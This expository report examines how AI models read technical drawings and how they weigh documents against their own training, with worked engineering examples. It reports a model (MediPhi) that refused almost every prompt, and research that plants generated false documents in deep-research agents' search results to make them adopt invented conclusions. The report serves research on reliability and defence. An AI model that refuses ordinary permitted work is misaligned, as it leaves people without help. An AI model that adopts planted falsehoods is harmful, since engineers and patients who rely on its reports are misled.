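*Enginuity* tests models on drawings from US military service manuals. In its first task, a model receives a drawing without the parts table and has to list every numbered part with a description. Across 494 drawings, GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL-32B each returned between 61% and 87% of the item numbers. GPT-5.2 Chat had the lowest score and often failed to produce a usable list for large drawings. Its score rose to 82% when it was prompted to work in steps.

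The four models' descriptions scored much lower, between 0.03 and 0.18. *Enginuity* scores descriptions from 0 to 1 by the words they share with the manual's, and gives a zero for every part the model missed.

The gap is real, but both scores are easy to misread. The first measures only whether an item number appears somewhere in the model's list, with no penalty for extra numbers. Item numbers usually run 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a model could score well partly by counting.

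The description score, however, is too harsh. The official wording is in a table the model never saw. *Enginuity* gives "self-locking nut" as an example of a harmless difference from the manual's "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE". But the published formula splits text only at spaces, so it treats "nut" and "nut," as different words, and this answer would score zero.

A second measure, which compares meanings instead of words, gives scores of 0.14 to 0.36. The best result works out at about 0.42 for each part the model found, which is low for two descriptions of the same object, so many of the descriptions were probably wrong. *Enginuity* therefore seems too generous in treating these scores as confirmation that the differently worded descriptions were correct. One failure it lists is a correct description attached to the wrong item number, most often where leader lines crowd together. The scores also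 exclude part numbers and quantities, which would matter most to a mechanic ordering spares.

The second task supplies the parts table along with the drawing. An expert wrote 60 questions about 12 drawings, some asking for a single fact and others requiring reasoning about a repair. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the four models' average scores ranged from 2.6 to 3.2. The four models usually found the right area of the drawing but missed quantities or misread part designations. Sixty questions are too few to rank the models, but they are enough to show that the models still made these mistakes when given the table.

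Only about 6% of *Enginuity*'s drawings are wiring or hydraulic diagrams. Nearly all the rest show assemblies and their parts, and reading them mainly involves matching numbers to objects. Reading schematics and piping drawings depends much more on following connections.

### Following the lines

In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well models read the connections in diagrams. Knossos is a set of 19,200 computer-generated diagrams of six kinds, including circuits, computer networks and workflows. A program generates the components and connections before drawing each diagram, so the correct answer is always available. The model must list every component and every connection.

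The score is F1, which combines the share of reported connections that are correct with the share of actual connections that the model reported. On components, GPT-5.6 scored 96.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.4%. Scores on connections were much lower. The last column of the table below comes from a separate collection of real diagrams.

| Model | Connections, all six kinds | Connections, circuits | Connections, real network-style diagrams |
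|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 81.1% | 77.0% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4% | 56.9% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 41.2% | 30.5% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.1% | 31.6% | 49.8% |
| Ariadne, based on Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.6% | 86.4% | 53.2% |

The newer commercial models scored far higher than GPT-4o on the generated diagrams, but on the real network-style diagrams Claude Opus 5 scored slightly below GPT-4o. The full set of real diagrams has only 162 images, so small differences mean little, but real diagrams remain difficult for the models.

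Most errors in reading diagrams come from tangled lines. GPT-5.6 scored 94.4% on simple diagrams but 76.8% on difficult ones, which have more components and more crossing lines. Arrow direction made almost no difference, so the typical error is following a line to the wrong end rather than reading an arrow backwards.

A model that reads 95% of connections correctly could still make at least one error in most diagrams. Knossos diagrams have about 23 connections on average. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would read all 23 correctly in only 31% of diagrams. Real errors cluster in crowded areas, so more diagrams would be entirely correct than this estimate suggests, but the crowded ones would contain more errors.

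Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called Ariadne, which uses small models trained to list the components first and then report the connections from about three components at a time. This avoids one long, error-prone list. It worked very well on diagrams like those in the training set, but most of the gain disappeared on the real network-style ones, partly because Ariadne identified components less well there. Giving it a perfect list of components raised its average score on the real diagrams from 60.9% to 78.2%, which removed less than half of the shortfall. The rest came from misreading the lines. GPT-5.6's score on the generated diagrams fell from 81.1% to 77.1% when it followed the same steps.

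A plant that keeps its documents on site may have to run a small model on its own computers, but small models have so far done poorly on industrial documents. *Procedural Knowledge Extraction from Industrial Troubleshooting Guides Using Vision Language Models* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and Emmanouilidis, 2026) tested two small models from 2024 on real Dutch troubleshooting flowcharts containing 536 connections. With a standard prompt, Qwen2-VL-7B found 27 of them and reported 324 that were wrong. Newer small models are better, and the scoring was strict, counting a connection only if the text of both boxes also matched closely.

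In *Learning to Ground Before Reading*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a newer small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on circuit-board drawings. Their main version correctly located only 27 of 78 blocks of text and tables on the test drawings, and an assistant can't follow a fabrication note it overlooks.

### One wrong connection

An invented piping drawing for the steel vessel shows how much a single connection can matter. A pump feeds a header (a shared supply pipe), and an isolation valve separates the header from the vessel. A relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high, sits on the header. The relief valve's line crosses another pipe close to the vessel, and the model follows the line to the wrong end.

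| Connections in the drawing | Connections the model reports |
|---|---|
| Pump to header | Pump to header |
| Header to isolation valve | Header to isolation valve |
| Isolation valve to vessel | Isolation valve to vessel |
| Header to relief valve | Vessel to relief valve |

A technician asks whether the vessel still has overpressure protection when the isolation valve is closed. A closed valve breaks the path through it, so removing it from the list shows what the vessel still connects to. In the drawing, the vessel then connects to nothing, so if its contents heat up, the pressure cannot reach the relief valve. In the model's version, the vessel connects directly to the relief valve, so the assistant wrongly answers that the vessel is protected.

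The reasoning is correct, and the model identified all five components. It also got three of the four connections right, for an F1 of 75%, close to GPT-5.6's average on circuits. Its score would have been the same if it had instead misread a harmless line to a pressure gauge. An operator therefore cannot tell from an average score how often a model gets a safety question wrong. Every later step that assumes the vessel is protected repeats the error.

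Conversely, if the relief valve were on the vessel but the model read it as being on the header, the assistant would report a design fault that does not exist.

### When the image and the text disagree

The Beech 1900D manual illustrated the trim drum incorrectly, although its written instructions were correct. A model that reads both has to follow one or detect the conflict. Several experiments have tested whether models follow the text or the illustration in such cases, and found no general rule.

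In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired photographs with false captions, such as a picture of a dog captioned as a cat. They asked four small models to report what was in either the image or the caption. Nearly all did worse than when they had only the image or only the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report the image even when asked about the caption, while LLaVA-1.5 made the opposite mistake on some photo collections.

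The difficulty of the question also matters. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) included a task fairly close to reading a schematic. Models had to decide whether two points in a network were connected, using a drawing of the network and a table of its connections that had been altered to give a different answer. The models, which included GPT-4o, tended to follow the table when there were few connections, but most followed the drawing almost exclusively when there were 32 or more. A long table of zeros and ones is hard to trace, so the models may have used whichever source was easier. This is a bad way to choose between sources in a specification, because a complicated wiring table may well be more up to date than the drawing.

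In both studies the image and the text were different kinds of evidence. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, removed that difference by presenting the same passage either as text or as a picture of the text. They chose questions to which a model gave the same answer five times from memory, and then supplied a passage that contradicted it. (How models weigh such passages in plain text is a larger subject, and the next section deals with it.) For each form, they measured how often the model switched to the passage's answer, and compared the two rates:

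gap = (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate) × 100

On one of the two sets of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 43, meaning it accepted the passage two and a half times as often when it came as an image as when it came as text. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 15, a ratio of about 1.4. On the other set, their gaps were 23 and 4. GPT-4o accepted images more often on one set and text more often on the other. The gap was small for most of the ten open models, although the LLaVA models accepted text more often. So a scan of a datasheet may influence a model differently from a text export of the same datasheet, even if the model reads both perfectly.

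Lee and colleagues then gave the models a text and an image that contradicted both each other and the model's memory. Reversing the order of the text and image switched the overall preference of 8 of the 13 models on the first set of questions and 6 on the second. InternVL3-8B, for example, mostly followed whichever came last, with a gap of −93 when the image came first and +59 when the text came first. In an ordinary retrieval system, the order depends on how a programmer assembled the prompt, and the user never sees it.

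Details of how a model processes images can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues made one model, Qwen2.5-VL, cut images into fixed-size views, as LLaVA does. Its gap went from +10 to −37 with no other change to the model.

These findings apply only partly to engineering documents. Hua and colleagues used everyday photographs, and Lee and colleagues used plain passages about general knowledge. The network drawings are closer to engineering diagrams, but they are bare graphs without symbols, and the models tested are old. None of the three studies tested a model on a manual whose illustration contradicts its instructions. But they do show that a model's choice between two sources can depend on factors unrelated to which source is right.

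### Asking the model to report mismatches

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether models report contradictions between an image and its text when told to. Half the pairs in each set matched and half did not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the network drawings, GPT-4o was right 67.6% of the time when the prompt simply asked it to report mismatches, but only 58.6% of the time when the prompt told it to examine the image, then the text, and then compare them.

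In a third method, the researchers ran the model once with only the drawing, once with only the table, and a final time to compare the two answers. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 81.3%. The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that the simple request caught about 41% of the mismatches, with false alarms on about 5% of the matching pairs, while separate readings caught about 79%, with false alarms on about 16%. Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a contradiction than to make a needless check.

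Separate readings help only if the model can answer the question from each source alone. The open models, which were weak at the task, stayed close to 50% with every method. GPT-4o did no better with separate readings than with the simple request on tasks about the shapes of functions, and did worse with them on photographs. Separate readings could work especially poorly for a schematic and its parts table, because each often lacks information that is in the other.

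General instructions to be even-handed can make a model less balanced. Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to consider the text and the image together. When the image came first, the instruction raised its gap from 2, which is almost perfectly balanced, to 71. When the text came first, the gap grew from 63 to 80. Extra training on conflicting examples helped Qwen2.5-VL somewhat, reducing its gap from 74 to 52 when the text came first, but it barely changed the opposite bias when the image came first.

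A model may have information about a mismatch that it does not use. Hua and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of their four models. On one set of photographs, the classifier used the final layers to distinguish matching from non-matching captions almost perfectly, even though the models' answers often confused the two. Using that information better might therefore help with photographs. It would not help if the model had traced the lines of a drawing wrongly, because the error would already be in the information being compared.

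### A faulty drawing or a faulty reading

If a model reports that a relief valve is on the wrong side of an isolation valve, either the drawing has a fault or the model has followed a line to the wrong end. The report looks the same in both cases, so how much to trust it depends on which is more common.

Suppose 20 of a plant's 1,000 drawings have such a fault, and the model finds 18 of them. Suppose it also misreads one in ten of the 980 sound drawings as faulty. It then raises 98 false alarms along with the 18 real ones, so only 16% of its alarms point to a real fault. If it misread only one sound drawing in a hundred and still found the same 18 faults, that share would rise to about 65%.

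Asking the model how confident it is does not show whether it has read a line correctly if it reports the same confidence for lines it has misread. Someone has to look at that part of the drawing, or compare the model's reading with an independent source, such as a connection list exported from the design software. A reported fault at least gives them a reason to check. In the vessel example, the misreading hid a fault, so the assistant's answer gave nobody a reason to check the drawing.

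## How a document's claims compete with what the model already knows

A model can read a datasheet correctly and still report a different figure from its training. It can also drop a correct answer from training in favour of a wrong one in the document. Researchers study both failures with the same basic experiment. They ask the model a question without any document and record its answer. Then they ask again with a document altered to give a different answer, and see which answer the model gives.

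### From ignoring the page to repeating it

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5, an early Google language model, to answer questions from retrieved passages. For questions it answered correctly, they replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number. One altered passage stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

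Their measure leaves out cases in which the model gave some third answer:

memorization ratio = old answers / (old answers + answers from the altered passage)

On questions like those in training, the ratio rose from under 15% in a model with 60 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. At the time, this suggested that bigger models would be more likely to stick with what they had learned in training when a document contradicted it.

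Longpre and colleagues treated the passage as right by definition, so they counted every old answer as a failure. These failures came partly from training. Models trained on less relevant passages relied more on memory, presumably because the passages had often been useless. When the researchers added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on familiar questions fell from almost 30% to under 3%. Developers can therefore use training to change how much a model defers to documents.

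Later experiments used more believable documents. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) took its substitute answers from datasets that list alternative answers to the same questions. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that argued for the false answer. According to Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models given such a passage as their only source switched to its answer about 96% of the time. If they also saw a passage that agreed with their memory, they tended to prefer the one that agreed.

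Jeripity Venkata attributes the reversal since 2021 to the quality of the documents. If only one name in a passage is swapped, the rest still describes the original person or place, and a model can detect the mismatch. This explanation is plausible, but his experiments did not test it. The models also changed, from small question-answering systems to assistants trained to follow instructions, which could explain much of the difference.

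### How far a wrong value can stray

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested both whether models reject wrong documents and whether they accept correct ones, because a model could reject every wrong document by ignoring all documents. Its dataset, on which Pham Van and Tran's system did poorly, has over 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. The researchers multiplied many of the numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names to varying degrees, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

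| Model | Followed the document when only the memory was right | Kept the memory when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

These 2024 models accepted wrong values far more often than they rejected right ones. Otherwise, they either chose correctly or gave an answer that came from neither the document nor their training. For example, GPT-4o gave 1977 as the year of a politician's appointment, although it had 1975 from training and the altered document had 1987.

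The size of the alteration clearly affected whether the model accepted it. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg. The medical reference gives 30 mg, and the model switched to 30 when it saw the correct page. It also switched to 45 mg when an altered page gave that figure, which is one and a half times the true maximum and an overdose. It stayed with 20 mg when the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. This is discouraging for specifications, because a sheet for the neighbouring vessel or last year's revision is more likely to be wrong by 50% than by a factor of ten.

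Wu and colleagues also measured the model's confidence in the answer it gave without the document, using the average probability of the answer's tokens. For every ten-point rise in that probability, the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. Even at the top of that range, a model certain of its answer would follow the document only 45 points less often than one with no confidence.

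Adding four related documents to the context also made the altered one less influential. GPT-4o accepted the altered document's wrong answer 38% of the time, down from 58%. But correct documents lost influence too. Claude Opus accepted the right answer from a correct document 78% of the time, down from 90%. A plant that attaches more manuals to each question may therefore gain accuracy on some questions and lose it on others.

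### Two candidate answers

When the next word of an answer should be a film director's name, the model may assign a high probability both to the name it learned in training and to the name in the document. The more probable name usually starts the answer. According to Jeripity Venkata, Jin and colleagues (2024) traced the two candidates to different attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in the text. Some heads mainly recall facts and others mainly bring in material from the context, though the division is not strict.

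Jeripity Venkata tested how familiarity affects the outcome, using 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. He gave five recent models a false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", and asked the question. In a second test, he had the models answer first, then showed them the false sentence and said that a new source disagreed. The last column below comes from a third test, on 100 of the questions, in which he told the models in the prompt to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

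| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

*Share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer*

When the models were given only the false sentence, the subject's fame hardly mattered except for Llama, which adopted the false answer less often for famous subjects. After the models had given their own answers, fame mattered for nearly all of them. Claude's odds of adopting the false answer fell by about 60% for every tenfold increase in the subject's Wikipedia page views. If Claude adopts a false claim about an obscure film 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1), the fitted trend predicts 89% for a film with ten times the views and 76%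 for one with a hundred times.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that a model defends an answer better after stating it. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the models in the second test were also told there was a disagreement, and that alone might have made them more careful. The models also answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so many of the answers they adopted replaced a wrong memory.

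Results for facts about film directors may not carry over to pressure ratings. But a model is probably less likely to accept a datasheet's error when it contradicts a published standard quoted on thousands of web pages than when it contradicts a standard for an obscure fitting, even if the model has learned both standards correctly.

### Telling the model which source to use

The wording of the prompt can determine whether a model adopts a document's false answer. The five models Jeripity Venkata tested always adopted it when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly did. Changing the instruction lowered the rate at which these three models adopted the false answer by about 90 percentage points on the same documents.

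In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that models followed documents much less. They collected questions with two defensible answers and kept those on which a model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then gave the model each question with a passage that supported its answer, a real passage that supported the other answer, or a passage rewritten to be implausible. For example, a model might attribute the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to debris from an asteroid impact. The plausible alternative is that Mars's gravity caused them, and the implausible one is that a dance party did.

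The model had to explain itself and then choose from four options. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, gave the required answer this often:

| Instruction | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passage | 87% | 70% | 42% |
| Ignore the passage | 77% | 26% | 48% |

Whether the model was supposed to use only the passage or only its memory, the other source interfered. An implausible passage hurt performance more than a plausible one when the model was supposed to use the passage, and less when it was supposed to use memory, which is consistent with implausibility making a model rely less on the passage. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly. When it was told to use only the passage, an implausible one lowered its accuracy by about 31 points. When it was told to ignore the passage, its accuracy was 89% with an agreeing passage,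 34% with a plausible contradiction and 72% with an implausible one.

The result for ignoring the passage is more robust than the result for using only the passage. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, with weaker and stronger instructions, and report the same pattern. Their figures support this for the instruction to ignore the passage. But under a neutral instruction to use only the passage, Mistral was right 45% of the time when the passage agreed with its memory and 58% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, the reverse of the main experiment.

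Several differences between the experiments may explain why Jeripity Venkata's models followed instructions so much better. His documents were single sentences that stated the answer, while Sun and colleagues used passages that sometimes required inference. When he told the models to rely on memory, he also warned them that the document might be wrong, which Sun and colleagues did not do. Sun and colleagues' plausible passages also supported answers that a reasonable person might accept, so switching to those answers was less foolish than accepting the wrong director for a film. The models and questions differed too, so these two experiments cannot show how much each difference contributed.

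A datasheet states a value outright, like the documents in one study, and the value is believable, like those in another. An operator who writes "use only the supplied datasheet" in the prompt can expect the model to follow an ordinary-looking value most of the time. The model is less likely to follow an odd value, because implausible passages did the most damage under that instruction.

Models are more likely to follow a document that explains its claims. When Sun and colleagues added a rationale to the plausible contradictions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it was told to use only the passage, but fell from 26% to 4% when it was told to ignore the passage. A datasheet note explaining why a rating is unusual might therefore make a model more likely to accept the rating, but a note defending a wrong rating would also make that rating more persuasive.

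### When the unusual value is right

Suppose a solenoid coil, a small electromagnet, opens the steel vessel's drain valve. Such coils commonly run on 24 V DC, but the manufacturer wound this one for 18 V to suit an older power supply, and the datasheet correctly lists 18 V. An assistant compiling a wiring list from the datasheet writes 24 V. The heat in a coil rises with the square of the voltage, so at 24 V this one gives off (24/18)² = 1.78 times as much heat as at 18 V and may burn out.

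Reviewers are unlikely to question that line, because they would expect 24 V too. As with the chip's unusual number of encryption rounds, the page is correct, and nothing in the wiring list shows that the assistant departed from it.

Suppose 2% of coils are non-standard, and one datasheet in 500 gives a wrong voltage for a standard coil. A sheet showing an unusual voltage is then right 91% of the time, because genuine exceptions (2%) outnumber misprints (about 0.2%). An assistant that replaced every unusual voltage with the standard 24 V would usually introduce an error. In a folder of bad scans where one sheet in 20 is wrong, only 28% of the unusual voltages would be genuine. An unusual value is worth checking, but whether it is probably a mistake depends on how often the library's sheets are wrong.

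ClashEval gives a rough idea of how often models replace a correct value. When only the document was right, models kept their own answer in 4 to 7% of cases. The rate may differ for values that are correct but unusual, which Wu and colleagues did not examine separately. The far-fetched values in their test were ones they had altered, so a model scored well by rejecting them. A model that treated a datasheet the same way would wrongly reject a genuine but surprising rating.

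Drug doses are the closest match in ClashEval to component ratings, since both are numbers with units. GPT-4o gave the right dose 86% of the time when given the correct page, compared with 99% for names and years. Wu and colleagues do not say how many of the wrong doses came from memory and how many from misreading or a badly posed question.

Other text in the context can also make a model more likely to give the typical value instead of the specified one. According to Sun and colleagues, Kortukov and colleagues (2024) found that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer from memory if that answer appeared anywhere in the document, even in passing. A datasheet for an 18 V coil could easily mention the more typical 24 V, such as in a table of other coils in the series.

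Making models more sceptical of documents can also make them more likely to keep a wrong answer from memory when the document is right. Wu and colleagues tested a correction that kept the model's unaided answer if the model was relatively more confident in it than in the answer it gave with the document. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, but the rate at which it wrongly kept its unaided answer roughly quadrupled. For Llama-3, that rate rose about ninefold. The dataset contains far more wrong documents than a controlled library would, so the correction looks more beneficial there than it would in a plant.

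A second model that checks the first may share its expectations. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and human graders compare answers with a reference. The humans agreed with one another more closely than with GPT-4o (0.90 against 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One question asked whether people can treat toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The model under test also answered yes, but repeated the passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was to compare the answer with the reference. A similar checker might mark a faithfully copied 18 V as an error.

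### Getting the model to show both answers

A bare "24 V" gives no hint of where the number came from. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, devised a prompt that makes the model show its work in five steps:

1. Write the answer that the document implies.
2. Write the answer from its own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, pick out the statement responsible and judge whether it violates established history or science.
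5. Resolve the conflict and give a final answer.

They tested it on general-knowledge questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Prompt | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 63.0% |
| Five steps | 67.2% | 78.1% |

The five steps helped most when the alteration was a swapped name, raising accuracy from 58% to 88%, but made no clear difference when it was a changed date or a distracting passage. A much simpler prompt, which told the model to use the document unless it conflicted with established facts, reached 73.5% on altered documents, so most of the 15-point gain came from asking the model to look for conflicts.

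The five-step prompt scored almost 18 points lower than the ordinary prompt on correct documents, which is a large loss. On these scores, it gives more right answers overall only if fewer than about 46% of the documents are correct. In a library where 95% are correct, the ordinary prompt would be right 84% of the time and the five-step prompt 68%. Chen and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnostic tool and not as a general defence, which seems right. The procedure also scored higher on altered documents than on correct ones. They suggest that many altered documents still contained enough other evidence to recover the answer, and that the automatic scoring may have credited hedged answers.

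The written steps do not always show how the model reached its answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by inserting a false line into the reasoning that said no conflict existed and the model would trust the document. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78% to 28%, though some of the drop may come from the model following the line as an instruction to trust the document. The accuracy of three Claude models changed by only a few percent, although the five steps had improved their scores on altered documents by 2 to 5 points. An engineer reading Claude's five steps would therefore have little assurance that they produced the final number.

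The answer in step 2 has the same weakness as the notes in Pham Van and Tran's system, because the model writes it with the document already in view. If the model were asked for the drain valve's voltage before seeing the datasheet, it would give 24 V from memory, and an engineer could see that this conflicts with the datasheet's 18 V. The model would still have no good way to resolve the conflict in step 4, since an 18 V coil is physically possible.

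### Values the model has never seen

All of these experiments need an answer from the model's memory to compare with the document, and some filter their questions heavily to get one. Sun and colleagues started with more than 13,000 questions for OLMo2-7B, a small open model, and kept 177, mostly because the model did not consistently favour one answer on the rest. Their results therefore describe facts for which a model already has a consistent answer, and their filter would have excluded a question about the wall thickness of vessel 4471.

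ClashEval's news questions concern events that were very recent when Wu and colleagues wrote the test. GPT-4o answered only 9% correctly without a document and 97% with the correct article. Models can evidently take an unfamiliar fact from a page and use it. But the 97% does not measure judgment, because a model that copied every article blindly would score just as well.

A model can be confident in an answer even when it has no knowledge to draw on. Llama-3's unaided answers to the news questions had an average token probability of 61%, but 7% of them were right. A model asked for the wall thickness of vessel 4471 without a datasheet might likewise answer 10 mm with some confidence, because many such vessels have walls about that thick. The standard experiment would record 10 mm as the model's prior knowledge and the datasheet's 8 mm as a conflict, even though the model has never encountered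 this vessel.

Such a guess could still help a model question a wall thickness of 0.8 mm, just as GPT-4o rejected 300 mg of olanzapine. It might also lead the model to replace a genuine but unusual thickness with a typical one. But if the wall is really 6 mm thick and the sheet lists 8 mm, both figures are ordinary, and the model has no basis in memory for choosing between them.

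## How signs of authority change what a model accepts

Even when a model remembers nothing it could compare with the datasheet for vessel 4471, it can still see the manufacturer's name at the top, the revision box and the terse technical wording. Such features are authority cues, which make a document look trustworthy but are not evidence for any particular figure in it.

Researchers have studied three signs of authority: who is said to be speaking, what kind of document it is, and how technical the language sounds. A real datasheet usually has the manufacturer's name, the official format and the technical wording together. But these cues don't always appear together, since a senior engineer can post casually on a forum and an apprentice can write in the style of a formal standard.

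### When a letterhead is evidence

A cue is fair evidence if it appears more often on correct documents than on wrong ones. Suppose a plant's document store holds 800 manufacturers' datasheets, of which 95% are right, and 200 pages copied from forums, of which 60% are right. Of the 1,000 documents, 880 (760 datasheets and 120 forum pages) are right, or 88%. An assistant that sees a manufacturer's letterhead should raise its estimate that the document is right from 88% to 95%.

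Now suppose someone pastes the letterhead onto the 80 wrong forum pages. Of the 880 pages that now have a letterhead, 760 are right, which is 86%. The letterhead has become a slight reason for doubt, because a page that has one is now less likely to be right than the average page. Copying a format costs almost nothing. (A digital signature is much harder to copy, and a later section covers those.)

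A genuine sign of authority can also fail to show which document is correct. The 40 wrong datasheets have the same letterhead as the 760 right ones, so the letterhead helps an assistant choose between a datasheet and a forum page, but not between two datasheets.

### False advice in hospital notes

The largest test of how the kind of document matters is a medical study in The Lancet Digital Health, in which Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 language models. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes how two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, one note falsely advised patients bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers also collected 140 examples of health misinformation from two public forums,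 and physicians checked a set of invented case descriptions.

The models had to judge whether the text contained anything medically incorrect. With a neutral prompt, they accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports acceptance rates for two of the sources, 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts.

The notes and the forum posts contained different claims, so the gap between them does not establish the conclusion of Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The posts contained well-known rumours, including one about inserting garlic into the rectum, and the models had probably seen many of them debunked in training. The false claims in the notes, which physicians had invented, were subtler, such as dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients.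 A doctor reading quickly might also miss more of the false claims in the notes than in the posts. To isolate the effect of the format, the researchers would have had to put the same claims in both kinds of document.

The researchers kept the claims the same when they tested the effect of a named authority. Science-Based Medicine quotes a prompt in which a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience "fully endorses" the recommendation. The endorsement raised overall acceptance from 32% to 35%. It increased acceptance of false claims in the discharge notes and invented cases, but made no material difference for the forum posts. Telling the models that many people supported a claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, perhaps because models have learned to associate that kind of argument with bad reasoning.

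Even the three-point rise does not isolate the effect of authority, because the prompts also differed in wording. The neutral prompt asked whether the recommendation contained anything incorrect, while the clinician's version asked whether the model considered it correct, which may have made the model more likely to say yes.

Acceptance rates varied far more between models than between prompts. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports a rate of 63.6% for the most susceptible model. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. According to The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*, models tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. One medical model, MediPhi,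 accepted none of the false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt, so a low acceptance rate doesn't show that a model can tell good advice from bad.

These rates may also be higher in ordinary use. The models were told to look for errors, but an assistant that summarises a discharge note or fills in a form from a datasheet usually isn't.

### Papers, posts and publishers

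*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when nobody asks the model to look for errors. The researchers studied deep research agents, which plan an investigation, search many times and then write a long report. For each of 100 tasks, they chose a false conclusion, had a language model write documents supporting it, and placed those documents among the agent's search results.

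One of the false conclusions is that a chemistry program called Gaussian 23 has a keyword, `isotropic_field`, that automatically solves a problem in simulating catalysts. This is close to a false specification. No such keyword exists, so an agent that believed the claim would recommend a software command that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues measured the false-conclusion adoption rate:

adoption rate = reports that endorse the false conclusion / all valid completed reports × 100

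A report counts only if it presents the conclusion as its own, rather than mentioning, quoting or refuting it. The language model DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote the misleading documents and also scored the reports. It agreed with human judges on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

The researchers varied the documents' apparent publisher and style separately. For the invented keyword, the publishers ranged from an "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" to a forum of software enthusiasts. The first results column shows the average for two open-source agent systems, each running on three models. Anything not listed in a row stayed at the default, a paper from a high-authority publisher.

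| Misleading documents | Six open configurations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority publisher, written as a paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Written as a blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| Written as a news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Written as a social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

Whether publisher or style matters more seems to depend on the system. In the open systems, changing the publisher from high to low authority reduced adoption by 14.8 points, and changing the style from a paper to a post reduced it by 23.5. Zhu and colleagues conclude that style is the stronger cue. In Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, the publisher had the larger effect, with a drop of 46 points compared with 26 for style.

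The comparison between publishers is cleaner than the one between papers and posts, because the researchers instructed the document generator to change only the apparent publisher and web address and to keep the writing equally good. Papers and posts differed in content as well as style. The paper about the invented keyword reports a test on 100 catalysts, the size of the error before and after, and a survey of 327 research groups, most of which the post leaves out. An agent might reasonably give more weight to a more detailed document, and the agents may also have found the longer documents more often in their searches.

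These figures may understate the publisher's effect. In at least one example, the keyword claim, even the forum version had to keep the false conclusion intact, including a supposed endorsement by a review in *Nature Catalysis*. The low-authority document therefore still cited an authoritative source.

The models could recognise these documents as false when asked. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, each with access to a search engine, had all classified as misleading. Three of those five models then ran the open-source agents, which still adopted the false conclusions. Without any misleading documents, no report reached the false conclusion. One misleading document raised the average rate to 54.7%, and adding four more raised it only to 58.3%.

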